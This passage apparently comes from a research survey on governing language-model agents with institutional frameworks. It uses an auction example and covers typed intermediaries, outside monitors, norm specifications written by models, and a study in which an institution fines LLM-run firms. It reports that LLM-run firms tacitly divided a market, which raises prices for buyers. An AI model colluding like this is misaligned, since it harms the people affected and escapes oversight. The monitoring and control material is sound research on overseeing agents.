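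| Connection | Buyer 1 bids 52 euros when the minimum is 55 | Buyer 1 wins at 60 euros and doesn't pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules in the prompt | The bid may reach everyone, and the auctioneer has to notice the mistake | Each agent has only its own reading of the conversation |
| Typed intermediary | The intermediary refuses the bid before anyone else hears it | The intermediary records the debt but can't force a payment |
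| Model inside a programmed agent | The agent's code can catch the mistake if its programmer wrote a check | The code can remember the debt, if the auction house trusts the code |
| Outside monitor | Everyone hears the bid, and the monitor reports it afterwards | The monitor detects the missed deadline and can trigger a sanction |

A designer can use several of these at once, and most of the systems below do.

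### Rules in the prompt

Asici, Gürcan and Kardas (2025), in *Towards Engineering LLM-Enhanced Multi-Agent Systems*, list ten methods of specifying a role, from least to most precise. The first is natural language, which role prompts use, and the others include diagrams, program code and mathematical languages such as Z. They recommend writing the role in one of the more precise forms and then translating it into plain language for the model. An auction house that did this could check its rules in ISLANDER or InstAL and generate every buyer's prompt from the same file, so the prompts would at least be consistent with one another.

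The house could also publish the rules for agents to fetch. *Governing Agents on the Web* (Charpenay, Baldoni and colleagues, 2023) compares ways to run an institution using ordinary web components. The simplest is a read-only server that publishes the current norms. If the house shortens the payment deadline from ten minutes to five, it edits one page and does not have to change the agents. The paper is not about language models, but they have an advantage here because they can read a norm that nobody has translated into an agent's programming language.

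This guarantees only that the model's inputs included the right version of the rule. The server has no information about who has read the page or what the buyers did afterwards.

### A bid through a typed intermediary

An intermediary is a program that turns the model's text into a typed message and checks it before it can have any effect. In the auction, the intermediary would do the job of AMELI's governor and also translate the text. Suppose buyer 2 leads with 50 euros, the minimum raise is 5, and buyer 1's user has told its model to bid no more than 80.

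1. Buyer 1's model writes "I'll go to 52 for the first lot."
2. A parser, which could be another language model or a simple program, turns the sentence into a typed message:

```
{"act": "commit", "lot": 1, "amount": 52}
```

3. The intermediary adds the sender and its role from its own register. It doesn't take them from the text, so the model can't bid as buyer 2 or speak as the auctioneer.
4. It compares the message with the template for a bid, which it matches, and tests the constraint. Since 52 is less than 50 + 5, the constraint fails.
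5. The scene stays as it was, and the other buyers hear nothing. Buyer 1's model gets back "Refused: the minimum bid on lot 1 is now 55 euros."
6. The model writes "Then 60." This sentence doesn't mention a lot, but the scene allows bids only on lot 1, so the parser can fill in the number.
7. The new message passes. The highest bid becomes 60, and the intermediary tells the other buyers.

Step 5 matters because agents need to know why they were refused. Jensen complained that MOISE+ refused roles to his Bomberman agents without a reason they could use. A hand-written agent would need code for each possible reason, whereas a language model can read an unfamiliar one and usually work out what to change. But a reason can also reveal confidential information. For example, "Refused: below the reserve price of 70" would reveal the seller's secret reserve price to every buyer.

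The intermediary guarantees that every act on the institution's record has the right form, comes from someone with the right role and satisfies the constraints, but not that the act is what the model meant. If the model writes "Sixty, if you include delivery", a careless parser could drop the condition and leave buyer 1 with a binding bid that it never made. A parser that turned 60 into 600 would do worse, and the intermediary would still accept the bid because 600 also satisfies the minimum raise. The house could guard against this by rejecting any message with a number that doesn't appear in the original sentence, or by asking the model to confirm the typed bid before it counts.

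Many current systems do not use a separate parser. Asici and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the agent's program sends the model a list of tools with descriptions, the model chooses one, and the program runs it. If "place a bid" is a tool with fields for the lot and the amount, the model fills in the typed message itself. This removes one source of misreading, although the model can still enter the wrong amount.

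A recent formal version goes further. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), an agent for role r is a function

`α_r : Slice(r) × Ω → Action(r)`

where Slice(r) is the part of the shared state that the role can see, and Action(r) is the set of typed actions that belong to the role. Ω stands for an outside source of answers, presumably including whatever a model happens to reply. Given the same slice and the same answers, the function always returns the same action. A conventional algorithm, a language model or a person typing at a terminal can all fill the role.

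The function has no input for messages from other agents. An auctioneer built this way would never read buyer 1's assurances that the money is on its way, unless the designer put such messages into the state the auctioneer sees. It would be hard to talk the auctioneer into opening lot 2 early, but buyer 1 also couldn't explain that its bank is closed. This is probably a good tradeoff for an auction, but it would suit a negotiation badly.

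On the web, a proxy server can act as the intermediary. Charpenay and colleagues give the example of organ allocation, where a hospital must not accept a donor after another hospital has offered a better match. If a hospital tries to, the proxy can change its confirmation into a rejection before it reaches the other hospital, and the first hospital finds out only from the reply. This is a strong form of control, but with language models it seems safer to send a refusal back to the sender. Otherwise, the sender's model would treat the organ as accepted until the reply arrived, and could act on that mistake.

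### ChatBDI and the cost of translation

Errors in step 2 of the bid could be common. In *Let Me Talk to You!*, Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando (2025) measured a similar step in ChatBDI, which lets people talk in plain language to agents written in Jason, the agent language of the JaCaMo platform. BDI stands for the beliefs, desires and intentions that such agents work with. The language model only translates, and the programmed agents make the decisions.

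ChatBDI adds an interpreter agent to an existing system. Jason allows one agent to teach another a new plan, so the interpreter can extend the other agents without changing their source code. It teaches each of them to list its vocabulary, to list its plans, and to report when it doesn't understand a message. A sentence from a user then goes through these steps:

1. The interpreter asks the recipient for its vocabulary, meaning the beliefs it holds and the events its plans react to.
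2. It compares the sentence with each item, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. If nothing is close enough, the user gets a "not understood" message and can rephrase.
3. Otherwise a language model identifies the speech act, such as telling or asking, and adapts the closest item to the sentence.

In one example, a user tells an agent that there is a bid of 255 euros for a flight from Paris to Athens on 15 December. This produces a "tell" message with the content bid(flight, december, 15, paris, athens, 255).

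Gatti and colleagues tried ChatBDI on the auction from JaCaMo's tutorial, which has one auctioneer and four bidders. A human user called giacomo typed two bids in plain language and won with the second. The auctioneer treated him like any other bidder. He could also ask the interpreter to describe another agent's plans. This helps a programmer find mistakes, but at a real auction a rival's plans might reveal how high it would bid. Gatti and colleagues acknowledge the security problem and want to restrict this access in later versions.

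They tested the translation separately on 229 sentences from ten domains, including banking, cooking and house building. The models were small enough to run on a laptop.

| Step | Average accuracy | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the closest item of vocabulary | 82.9% | 87.3% |
| Identify the speech act | 63.6% | over 90% |
| Produce exactly the right content | 25.2% | 45% |
| Get both speech act and content right | 17.5% | not reported |

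These figures probably understate how well the method works. The averages include weak models and settings that nobody would choose for real use. Some errors were only in capitalisation or quotation marks, which a few lines of code could fix. Today's larger models would very likely score much higher.

But the test was lenient in other ways. The vocabulary given to the content step already included the right predicate name, and there were only three speech acts to choose from. The scoring also masked numbers. If this means that any number counted as correct, the results would not show whether a bid of 60 had become 600, which is probably the most serious mistake in an auction.

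The whole translation process took 10.7 seconds per sentence on average. In the auction scene described earlier, a lot closes 30 seconds after the last valid bid, and refused messages don't reset the clock. A buyer that needed three attempts at that speed would take 32 seconds and lose the lot.

ChatBDI runs on JaCaMo, but Gatti and colleagues describe no MOISE organisation in it. The auctioneer's code determines what counts as a bid, and no norm obliges the winner to do anything. Gatti and colleagues also discuss earlier work linking Jason to language models. Frering and colleagues used GPT-4o to interpret instructions to a robot, but the system handled only one command, to go to a position. Ciatto and colleagues had models generate plans for Jason agents.

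### A model called from a plan

*astra-langchain4j* (Collier, Beaumont and Ciortea, 2026) describes a language-model library for ASTRA, an agent programming language in the same family as Jason. The library lets a plan send a question to a model and continue with the answer. The programmer writes a prompt with gaps, which the library can fill from the agent's beliefs. A second template extracts values from the reply. For example, a prompt for noughts and crosses specifies the answer format "Play X at 1, 2", and the template extracts the two numbers.

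Collier and colleagues built three small examples in ASTRA. In the travel planner, four assistants with different prompts take turns planning a trip to Nepal. A coordinating agent sends an assistant a request, and the assistant sends back an agreement and then its result. Only the message envelope is typed, and the content is free text. In the published code, the assistant agrees to every request, whoever sends it. Each role consists of a name, a description and a prompt, with no duties or permissions. ASTRA's agents are therefore programmed, but their roles are still prompts, and there is no organisation layer.

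In noughts and crosses, the model played against a simple program that always took the first free square. A model that only had to name a square lost consistently, and sometimes chose a square already taken. Asking the model to review its own moves didn't help, because it sometimes rejected every available move. Another version first asked whether the player was in danger of losing. It beat the program consistently for a while, but lost to it when Collier and colleagues reran the code on a later day.

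In the third example, the model had to plan how to stack blocks. It correctly planned the tower a, b, c, which was close to the example in its prompt, but failed on b, a, d.

Collier and colleagues give no scores or numbers of games for these results, and the models they name, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are old. Their conclusion that models can't reason well enough for such tasks is probably out of date. The taken square still shows why a model's moves need checking against the board. The template accepted the reply because it had the right form, and nothing checked whether the square was empty. The simple opponent did check this before each of its own moves. Applying the same test to the model's answers would have prevented illegal moves, though not bad play.

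### Norms inside a programmed agent

Outsiders can rely on a check like that one only as far as they can rely on the programmer who wrote it. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) proposes building such checks into every agent as a standard component that reads explicit norms. The proposal is meant for future teams in which a few people work with dozens or hundreds of software agents that write and test code.

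Their agents use AgentSpeak, the language that Jason extends. A plan can ask a model for a judgement, such as whether a task is feasible, before it runs, and can then ask the model to write the code. Norms are kept separate from plans. Each has four elements: a subject, an object, a condition and a consequence. In their example, the coding agent (the subject) expects the testing agent (the object) to test for privacy leaks once a task is complete. In the auction this would be

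```
{subject: auctioneer, object: buyer1,
 antecedent: sold(lot1), consequent: paid(lot1)}
```

A component called the normative reasoner applies the norms at three points:

- It rejects or revises a goal that would break a norm, such as a goal that involves storing private data.
- It filters out plans that would break one. An agent with a choice of ways to build a login page would drop the one that writes secret keys into the code.
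- It monitors what the agent does. If a logging tool records users' addresses by accident, the monitor notices and removes them.

Agents also make commitments to one another, in the form C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). When a team leader writes "I'll review the pull request in the next 24 hours", a model turns it into a commitment to the coding agent to finish the review within 24 hours, on condition that the code has been submitted. If the leader misses the deadline, the violation can trigger a new commitment, such as passing the review to someone else. The leader's 24 hours start now, but in the formal version they could also start when the code arrives.

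Dam and colleagues have implemented the core of the single agent. They leave the norms between agents, the commitments and all the experiments to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the approach makes teams more reliable.

Their printed sample also has mismatched names, a problem that affects MOISE goals and InstAL events too. The agent stores its project's address as project_url, but the plan for fetching the project looks for project_repo, so the plan would never run as printed.

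The design suits a company that builds its whole team of agents better than it suits an auction house, which would rely on each buyer's developer to include the reasoner and leave it on.

### The role as a software object

Asici and colleagues propose making an agent's role an object in the running program, with its own data and a list of actions, instead of only text in the model's context. They allow five types of action: local code, a call to a web service, a tool the model selects, a tool reached through the Model Context Protocol (an open standard for connecting models to tools and data), and a reply the model writes.

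An auctioneer role could use most of these. It could close a lot with local code, because finding the highest bid only takes arithmetic. It could check a payment by calling the bank, and use the model to answer a buyer's question about a painting. The designer thus decides, for each action, whether a model's judgement is acceptable. When the agent needs the model, the program builds the prompt from the role object, filling in the agent's name, the role, the environment and the available tools.

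This makes a role easier to test and reuse than a paragraph of instructions. But in the design of Asici and colleagues, each role object belongs to one agent. It describes what the agent can do in its role, but it doesn't include duties to other agents or give the institution a way to enforce them. They hadn't validated the architecture but planned case studies.

*A Hybrid Role-Based Reference Architecture for LLM-Enhanced Multi-Agent Systems* (Aşıcı and Gürcan, 2026) later turned the design into a set of Java annotations. Developers label the parts of their code that represent roles and actions, and the program checks these labels while it runs. A hotel reservation example shows that developers can build a system this way, but not how often its agents go wrong compared with agents that use prompts alone.

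### LAMAS and its position agents

*LAMAS* (Dellen, Köhler-Bußmeier and colleagues, 2026) separates the role from the agent that fills it by dividing each participant into two. A position agent is part of the organisation and holds the role's permissions, obligations and protocols. A member agent fills the position and makes the decisions. The member can be a language model, a conventional program or a person with a user interface. Dellen and colleagues compare the pair to an interface and its implementation in programming.

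The paper's example is an auction marketplace. The organisation defines positions for providers and bidders and the protocol between them, without specifying how a bidder decides on a price. In the running example, buyer 1's position agent would hold the permission to bid and, after the sale, the duty to pay 60 euros. Members can resign and the organisation can replace them, but the set of positions stays fixed unless someone changes the organisational model. If buyer 1's language model failed and a person took over, the debt would presumably stay with the position, which would avoid the problem in MOISE of a winner escaping a debt by giving up the role.

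The position agents also run a continuous cycle. They collect observations and use rules to decide whether something needs doing. If it does, they form a team, negotiate a plan and carry it out, each consulting its own member along the way. Some plans act on the world, such as the sale of a lot, and others change the organisation, for example by adding a position or altering a protocol. Before a change to the organisation, a simulator predicts its effects using a simplified statistical model of the members.

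It is unclear whether a position agent can block its member's forbidden actions, such as a bid of 52 euros in an auction, or only disapprove of them. Dellen and colleagues write that internal communication between the position agent and its member guarantees that the member meets the role's specification, but they leave out the details. They also write that an organisation prevents forbidden actions. Yet their simulator has a parameter for how eagerly members follow the constraints of their positions, which only makes sense if members can ignore them.

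The ability to change its own rules can help an organisation, but it could also lead the organisation to accept violations. Suppose the auctioneer keeps opening lots before the last winner has paid. LAMAS is meant to detect such departures by process mining, which reconstructs from event logs how work actually proceeded and compares this with the design. The organisation could then correct the auctioneer or change the rule to match what the auctioneer does. Faster sales might even improve the performance indicators that guide the adaptation, which would favour changing the rule.

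Dellen and colleagues present an architecture and formally model its engine as a Petri net, a type of diagram for processes that run in parallel. They report no experiment. They have deep Q-learning in mind as the learning method for the adaptation, but regard how to apply it to organisations of language-model agents as an open question.

### Watching from outside

Process mining works from logs, so it finds problems only after they occur. To respond sooner, an institution has to see individual acts as they happen. The runtime monitor that Engelmann and colleagues attached to JaCaMo does this by copying every message. Charpenay and colleagues describe an alternative that doesn't copy messages. In their organ example, a hospital needs a certificate to accept or reject an offer. If each certificate is valid for only one offer, the hospital has to get a new one from the institution for each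 decision. The institution's server can then keep a history, recognise violations and refuse certificates to offenders.

An auction house could issue a certificate for each bid and refuse one to any buyer with an overdue debt. Buyers would still talk directly to the auctioneer, in free text if they liked, so the refusal would have an effect only if the auctioneer ignored bids without a certificate. Charpenay and colleagues therefore rate this server as able to update norms and track the institution's state, but rate only the proxy as also able to guarantee sanctions.

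They also consider making the institution an agent on the same level as the others. This offers the weakest control, because the institution's power to monitor and sanction would depend on how the other agents behave. But agents could question its decisions. A buyer suspended despite paying on time could complain to it, and the dispute might lead the house to revise its rules. This seems useful when a model produces some of the events by reading free text.

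Loosening control later is easier than tightening it. If all messages already pass through a proxy, the proxy can redirect some of them. Charpenay and colleagues point out that agents that already communicate directly have to be rebuilt before an institution can mediate between them.

### The record, platform by platform

A short literature search found no published run of ISLANDER and AMELI with language-model agents, though one may exist. The platform has handled demanding designs before. Carrel, an early-2000s design for allocating organs and tissues in Spain, used ISLANDER and its governors, and Charpenay and colleagues took their organ example from it. AMELI's governors work regardless of how an agent reasons, so only a translator like the one in the worked example is missing. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) cites AMELI as a forerunner because of this independence from agents' internals,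 but tests its own institution.

ChatBDI uses language models in Jason and JaCaMo as translators for programmed agents, but the search found no run in which language-model agents held MOISE roles and committed to missions. The Moise project intends its specifications for platforms to enforce and for agents to reason about, and a language model could probably read one without changes.

A language model could be connected to JaCaMo's boards by offering it each operation, such as adopting a role or committing to a mission, as a tool. Bădică and colleagues observe that language-model tools, unlike JaCaMo's artifacts, are mostly calls that keep no state. The board would record buyer 1's debt, but a model that only calls tools wouldn't be alerted when a new obligation appeared there. The surrounding program would have to read the board before every decision and put the current obligations into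 the prompt.

The search found no runs for OperA or InstAL either, though it was briefer for these two. The closest precedents, AORTA and J-InstAL, both connected to Jason agents whose decision rules were written by programmers. InstAL may be easier to connect than OperA, because agents can already query it to check whether an act would be a violation. A program could run that check on every act the model proposes and show the model the result.

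Most researchers who have put language models under institutional rules have built new systems to do it. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, uses seven language-model agents and has the database enforce limits on what information each can access, so the limits don't depend on the agents' cooperation. Others have built institutions that sanction language-model firms in a simulated market or block invalid acts in settlements and negotiations. These results bear on regimentation and sanctions in general, but not on whether AMELI's templates or MOISE's missions suit a language model.

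A direct test would need little new software. JaCaMo's tutorial auction already runs with ChatBDI, and a person has bid in it in plain language. Someone could replace the bidders with language models, add a MOISE norm that obliges the winner to pay, and compare how often winners pay on time when the norm is on the board and when the same rule is only in their prompts.

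## Can language models write the specifications?

The MOISE norm for that test is a single line, but a real auction house has a rulebook that covers deposits, disputes, withdrawn lots and late collection. Turning a rulebook like that into a specification by hand was one of the main difficulties with the older frameworks. The people who know the rules rarely know the formal language, and Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026) point out in *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* that information also gets lost when these people explain the rules to engineers. Machine learning is an alternative, but it needs large sets of labelled examples, such as recorded norm violations, and few exist. Legal researchers have the same problem, which *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) calls the knowledge representation bottleneck.

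Language models read ordinary prose and write code, so they might remove the work of writing specifications by hand. People who discuss this often conflate whether a specification runs with whether it is faithful to the rulebook. A specification runs if the compiler accepts it and it computes a result. It is faithful if it permits, forbids and requires the same things as the rulebook. A compiler can settle whether a specification runs, but no program can settle faithfulness in the same way, because it would first have to interpret the rulebook.

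### From short descriptions to a running protocol

Kouvaras and colleagues tested the idea on agent societies with powers, obligations and sanctions. Their method, genRTEC, produces rules in the Run-Time Event Calculus (RTEC), a logic-programming language for monitoring streams of events. As in InstAL, events start and end fluents. RTEC fluents can also have values other than true and false, and the software computes the time intervals during which each value holds. A rule from a committee-voting protocol looks like this:

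```
initiatedAt(voted(V, M) = aye, T) :-
    happensAt(vote(V, M, aye), T),
    holdsAt(status(M) = voting, T).
```

If V votes aye on motion M at time T while M is open for voting, the institution records V's vote as aye from T on.

The model receives five kinds of prompt:

- R introduces the predicates of RTEC.
- S gives the syntax of the rules, with examples from ship monitoring.
- E lists the actions of the agents in the new system.
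- B supplies background facts, if the system needs any.
- G describes one part of the system in English and asks for the rules. The user repeats it for every part.

R and S are the same for every system. The model gets no feedback on its rules and no examples from the protocol it has to formalise.

The researchers wrote the source texts themselves, with a short paragraph for each part of a protocol, rather than using rulebooks. They found by experiment that it helped to number the alternatives, state when a property starts and stops, and warn the model that some terms would come later. So a person had already divided the rules into parts, named every action and removed most of the vagueness, which is much of a knowledge engineer's job. The experiment therefore tests models' ability to code the rules more than their ability to analyse them.

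GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each generated specifications for seven applications, five times each. Three of the applications were agent protocols: a negotiation over digital goods (15 rules in the hand-written version), committee voting (15 rules), and a formal argument in which two agents dispute a claim and a third declares the winner (24 rules). The others were ship monitoring, city transport, activity recognition in video, and clinical guidelines.

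Kouvaras and colleagues compared the generated specifications with hand-written ones. They ran both on the same data, at least 100,000 messages per protocol, and calculated an f1-score, which combines the share of computed intervals that are correct with the share of correct intervals that were computed. They also measured how closely the generated rules resembled the hand-written ones, to estimate how much correction a person would have to do.

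In every application with test data, at least one model achieved a perfect or almost perfect F1-score. Claude's score was perfect in negotiation, voting, transport and activity recognition, and almost perfect in ship monitoring. GPT-5's score was perfect in the argumentation protocol. The clinical guidelines had no test data, but the generated rules were almost identical to the hand-written ones.

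These are good results, but the best model was not the same each time, and a user without a hand-written version for comparison wouldn't know whether to trust Claude or GPT-5. The hand-written rules for negotiation and voting were also public, so the models may have seen them in training. Kouvaras and colleagues kept their argumentation rules private to avoid this, so GPT-5's perfect score there is the most convincing. However, they wrote both those rules and the English descriptions, so the two probably match more closely than an outsider's rulebook would match anyone's formalisation.

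### Errors that still run

| Error | Example | Model | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Or" became "and" | A concession should take effect if it is unobjectionable or if nobody objects. The generated rule required both. | Claude, argumentation | Too few concessions took effect |
| Missing rule | No rule reset the votes when a new round began | Gemini, voting | Old votes could affect later rounds |
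| Extra argument | The buyer's duty to send a payment order to a server also named the merchant | GPT-5 and Gemini, negotiation | The duty held at the right times, but the program ran much more slowly |
| Superfluous rules | A rule ended a status that another rule already ended | GPT-5 and Gemini, voting | None on the results |

The missing reset is probably the most worrying of these errors, because the specification works in the first round of voting and anyone who tests only one round will miss the problem. The extra argument was a much smaller error than the f1-score suggests, because the scoring counted a duty in an unexpected form as wrong. But the form could matter in a live system, where another program looking for the duty in its expected form wouldn't find it.

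### Letting the model see the solver's output

Kouvaras and colleagues plan to feed the compiler's output back to the model so it can revise its rules. Other researchers have already tried this on the logics closest to InstAL.

*LLM+AL* (Ishay and Lee, 2025) uses an action language called BC+, whose rules resemble InstAL's consequence rules. For example, "move(B,L) causes loc(B)=L" means that moving block B to L changes the block's location to L. The model, o1-preview, declares a vocabulary, writes the relevant knowledge in English and translates it into rules. It then revises its program using the output of the BC+ reasoner. It also writes small test queries and marks whether each should have a solution. For a river-crossing puzzle, a query that puts too many people in the boat should have none.

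The test set had 30 puzzles, 17 of which were versions of the missionaries and cannibals problem. Before revision, 7 of the 30 programs ran and 5 gave the right answer. After revision, 26 ran and 15 gave the right answer. The number of programs that ran but were wrong therefore rose from 2 to 11.

This is because errors in the declarations fell from 32 to 12, but errors in the rules fell only from 31 to 25. Of those 25, 12 were missing rules, 8 were rules that encoded part of the puzzle incorrectly, and 5 were constraints that the puzzle didn't contain. For example, in one version only one missionary and one cannibal can row, and the model added a rule that those two could not share the boat. People could repair the remaining programs with about two or three corrections each. The model is from 2024 and is weak by today's standards, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the totals.

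The pattern recurs in later work by the same researchers. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) had models write answer set programs and revise them using the solver's output. InstAL translates its specifications into programs of this kind. The table shows the errors that four reasoning models left in their final programs for three sets of logic puzzles.

| Error in the final program | Without revision | With revision |
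| --- | --- | --- |
| Does not compile | 360 | 18 |
| Runs out of time | 17 | 9 |
| Finds no solution | 116 | 104 |
| Finds a wrong solution | 117 | 127 |

Revision removed almost all the syntax errors but almost none of the errors in meaning. Wrong solutions became slightly more common, and Ishay and Lee think this is because some programs that had failed to compile now ran and gave wrong answers. Each model decided when its own program was good enough, and the share of approved outputs that were wrong ranged from 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3.

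This work also found that a short syntax guide helped more than a long one, which would matter to anyone who tried the same with InstAL, a language with few published examples for a model to learn from. On the hardest grid puzzles, the reasoning models made 84 syntax errors without a guide, 41 with a 22,000-token guide and 16 with a 2,600-token guide. They also left out 46 of the puzzle's constraints without a guide, 66 with the long guide and 32 with the short one.

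The choice of logic also matters. Rulebooks contain many exceptions, and answer set programs can express "A if B, unless C" directly. On a benchmark of reasoning with exceptions, models that wrote answer set programs scored 92.9% on questions about what must follow from the rules. Models that wrote for SMT solvers, which are widely used but lack default rules, scored 35.8%, close to guessing.

### A separate agent to check the program

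In Ishay and Lee's systems, the same model writes and approves the program. In *ALM–ASP*, presented at the KR 2026 conference, Rodriguez Reiners, Tarzariol and colleagues divide the work between two agents that both run on GPT-5. The Modeler can add, replace and remove rules and run the solver. The Validator can read and run the program but not change it, and it starts each check with only the original problem description and the current program. It explains any fault it finds to the Modeler, for up to five rounds.

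Their example is a map-colouring problem in which every node needs a colour. The faulty rule is

```
{color(N,C) : col(C)} <= 1 :- node(N).
```

This gives each node at most one colour, so the solver can return a "solution" that leaves some nodes uncoloured. The solver reports no error because the program is valid code. The Validator has to compare the rule with the description and ask for "= 1" instead.

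On ten problems chosen because they needed many rounds of correction, ALM–ASP solved all ten and CP-Agent, a general coding agent with one model in a loop, solved nine. Rodriguez Reiners and colleagues also used problems from three programming contests for human experts, and counted the instances solved:

| System, all using GPT-5 | 2021 (of 50) | 2022 (of 50) | 2023 (of 25) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
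| One prompt, no solver | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| CP-Agent | 10 | 38 | 15 |
| ALM–ASP | 20 | 40 | 10 |

Access to the solver clearly helped. The evidence for a separate checker is weaker, because CP-Agent won in 2023 and the sample is only 15 problems. Rodriguez Reiners and colleagues say the output still needs human verification.

Programs written by newer models are still more likely to run than to be correct, but the gap has narrowed. *DatalogBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 136 tasks in Datalog, a simpler relative of answer set programming. With a coding agent that could run its programs, GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 wrote programs that compiled more than 99% of the time. The programs gave exactly the right output on 83.1% and 86.8% of tasks, respectively. Each agent could check its work against one example, but 11% to 13% of the programs that passed this check failed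 on other inputs.

All these benchmarks have an answer key, whereas an auction house that formalises its rulebook has none.

### A payment rule that runs but is wrong

The following mistranslation is constructed for illustration and does not come from any experiment. Suppose the rulebook has the sentence "The winner must pay within ten minutes, and before the next lot opens." An InstAL obligation has only one deadline, and a model might choose the opening of the next lot:

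```
intSell(A, L) initiates pow(intPay(A, L));
intSell(A, L) initiates
    obl(intPay(A, L), intOpen(M), latePayment(A, L)) if next(L, M);
```

Only the declaration of the obligation changes from the earlier specification, where the deadline was timeUp(L), the event that marks the end of the ten minutes. The new version should compile, and it looks like a close translation of the second half of the sentence.

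| Test trace | Intended rule | Faulty rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer 1 wins lot 1 and pays | Buyer 1 owns lot 1, and lot 2 can open | The same |
| Buyer 1 wins lot 1, and ten minutes pass without payment | Late payment recorded, and lot 2 can open | No violation, and lot 2 can't open until buyer 1 pays |
| Buyer 3 wins lot 2, the last lot | Buyer 3 must pay | Buyer 3 has no duty to pay |

The fault in the second trace is a circular dependency. The auctioneer has no power to open lot 2 until buyer 1 pays or defaults, but buyer 1 can default only if lot 2 opens. One buyer could therefore hold up the whole sale without breaking a rule.

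A designer who tested only a successful sale would miss this. A solver query could find it without anyone having to think of the right trace:

```
letOff :- observed(timeUp(L), I), holdsat(pow(intPay(A,L)), I),
          not occurred(latePayment(A,L), I).
:- not letOff.
```

This selects histories in which the ten minutes end, the winner hasn't paid, and no violation occurs. The intended specification has no such history, but for the faulty one the solver would return open(lot1), bid(buyer1, lot1), hammer(lot1), timeUp(lot1).

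The query works because its author knew that an unpaid lot should produce a violation after ten minutes. A model that misread the sentence might well repeat the mistake in its query, which is a weakness of the self-written tests in LLM+AL. The Validator in ALM–ASP reads the description separately, but it runs on the same model as the Modeler and may make the same mistake. It would be safer for people who know the auction to decide what should happen in a few dozen short histories, including defaults, ties and the last lot of the day, before any model writes a rule.

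An auctioneer wouldn't need to learn the logic. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a language model to explain, in plain language, the counterexamples that a model checker finds when normative rules are inconsistent. The faulty payment rule isn't inconsistent, so the paper's checks might not flag it, but the same kind of explanation would suit the solver's four-event history: buyer 1 wins lot 1, ten minutes pass, buyer 1 hasn't paid, and there is no penalty. An auctioneer would see at once that this is wrong. The explanation would also come from a language model, so the auctioneer should see the four events next to it.

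## Do sanctions from an outside institution change what language-model agents do?

A specification can match the rulebook and still fail because the agents ignore it. The auction institution can record that buyer 1 paid late and impose a 10 euro fine, but this deters late payment only if the prospect of a fine affects what buyer 1 does. In the J-InstAL simulation, large and frequent fines reduced cheating, but a programmer had written the formula those agents used to weigh fines. A language model has no such formula; it usually learns about a fine by reading about it, and may not take it into account.

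The most direct test so far is *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). They built a new institution in the tradition of AMELI, the software that runs electronic institutions, and used it to police two firms run by language models. The firms decide how much of each of two products to make, and the institution forbids them to divide the market between them.

### How two firms divide a market

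In Cournot competition, named after a nineteenth-century economist, firms choose quantities and the price falls as total output rises. The experiment follows an earlier one by Lin and colleagues, in which the price of each product was

P = 100 − Q / 2

where Q is the two firms' combined output of that product. Each firm could make up to 100 units per round in total. Suppose that firm 1 can make product A for 40 dollars a unit and product B for 50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs.

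If each firm chooses its best response to the other, they reach the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its own quantities alone. They can both earn more if each makes only the product that is cheaper for it to produce and leaves the other to its rival. The two outcomes for these costs are as follows.

| | Competition | Divided market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm 1 makes | 47 of A, 27 of B | 60 of A, none of B |
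| Firm 2 makes | 27 of A, 47 of B | none of A, 60 of B |
| Price of each product | $63 | $70 |
| Profit per firm per round | $1,444 | $1,800 |

When firms divide a market, buyers pay more and get less. Lin and colleagues gave firms run by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 no way to send messages, yet the firms divided the market in all ten runs reported for unequal costs.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instructed each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The model received prices, quantities, profits and market shares from up to 30 rounds, along with its own notes from earlier rounds. The prompt also encouraged it to try many allocations and to settle on one only when confident that it was the most profitable.

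They measured market division in two ways. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 if two firms share it equally and 1 if one firm has all of it. Specialisation is the coefficient of variation of a firm's output across the two products, which is 0 if it makes the same amount of each and 1 if it makes only one. They sorted the runs into tiers from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) by how far each measure exceeded its value under Cournot–Nash competition. In the example above, concentration is 86% above the competitive level and specialisation is 267% above it, and either alone would put the run in tier 4.

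### A graph of good and bad standing

The institution's rules are in a machine-readable file called the manifest, which the researchers fixed before each run. Its core is a governance graph, which shows the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. The states describe the firm's standing with the regulator. An electronic institution has a similar graph for each scene, but with stages of a conversation as the states.

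| State | Consequence for the firm | Way out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active | None | Evidence of collusion leads to a warning |
| Warning | A public notice, with no cost | Back to active when it expires, or on to a fine |
| Fined | Loses 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and at least $200 | Clean rounds, or a credit earned by good conduct |
| Credited | A short period of rehabilitation | Back to active |
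| Suspended | Makes nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds | Back to active when it expires |

The norms follow a grammar for describing institutions that the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom proposed in 1995. Each norm states who it applies to, whether it obliges, permits or forbids, what conduct it concerns, what that conduct applies to, under what condition, and what happens if the norm is broken. One norm obliges any firm to choose its quantities independently. Its condition is that the detector has found evidence of collusion, and its "or else" clause moves the firm from active to warning status. The condition determines when the institution checks the norm, although read literally it would oblige firms to act independently only after the detector had found such evidence.

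A round goes like this:

1. The institution puts a notice in each firm's prompt with the firm's status, any penalties, and how to recover.
2. Each model proposes its quantities in a fixed format.
3. A detector, which the researchers call the Oracle, examines the public record for four signals: firms changing output in the same direction at once, firms' quantities staying close together for several rounds, high concentration, and high specialisation. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model.
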